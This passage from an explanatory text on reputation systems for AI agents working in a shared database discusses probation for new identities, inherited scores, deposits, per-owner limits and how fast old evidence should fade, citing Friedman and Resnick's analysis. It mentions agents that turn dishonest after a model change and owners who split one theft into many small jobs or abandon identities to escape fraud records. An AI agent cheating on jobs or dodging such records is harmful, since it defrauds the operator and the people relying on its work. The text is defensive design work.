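### Probation and faster decay

Probation makes a new identity less valuable for a limited time. If newcomers earn nothing for five periods and then earn the full 10, the honesty limit is about 37, almost the same as when a new identity is permanently worth 6. An honest newcomer also loses about the same amount, 41.

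Friedman and Resnick's analysis implies that restricting newcomers to small jobs during probation is less efficient than having them transfer something of value to established members, because the restriction leaves useful work undone. The database's operator could, for example, ask newcomers to contribute data or accept lower pay. Some restriction on difficult work is still sensible, though, because small jobs reveal whether an agent is competent, which their model doesn't consider.

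An inherited score is enough for a job on which cheating would gain less than 9, but she could also require a deposit or an established owner for jobs with more at stake. The limit should apply to all of an owner's agents together. Otherwise, the owner could split one large theft into a hundred small ones.

Making old evidence fade faster exposes an agent sooner after it turns bad, as with Cairn's ratings, but it also lets a new identity catch up sooner, because established agents keep less of their advantage. In the earlier example, the limit is 31.6 if a new identity needs 20 periods to become as valuable as the old one, but 14.7 if it needs only five. Faster decay therefore protects better against a sudden change of model than against an owner who plans to cheat.

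The operator can get some of each benefit by letting ordinary results fade quickly while keeping proven fraud on record for years. But keeping fraud on record helps only if the record is tied to the owner, who could otherwise abandon it the same day.
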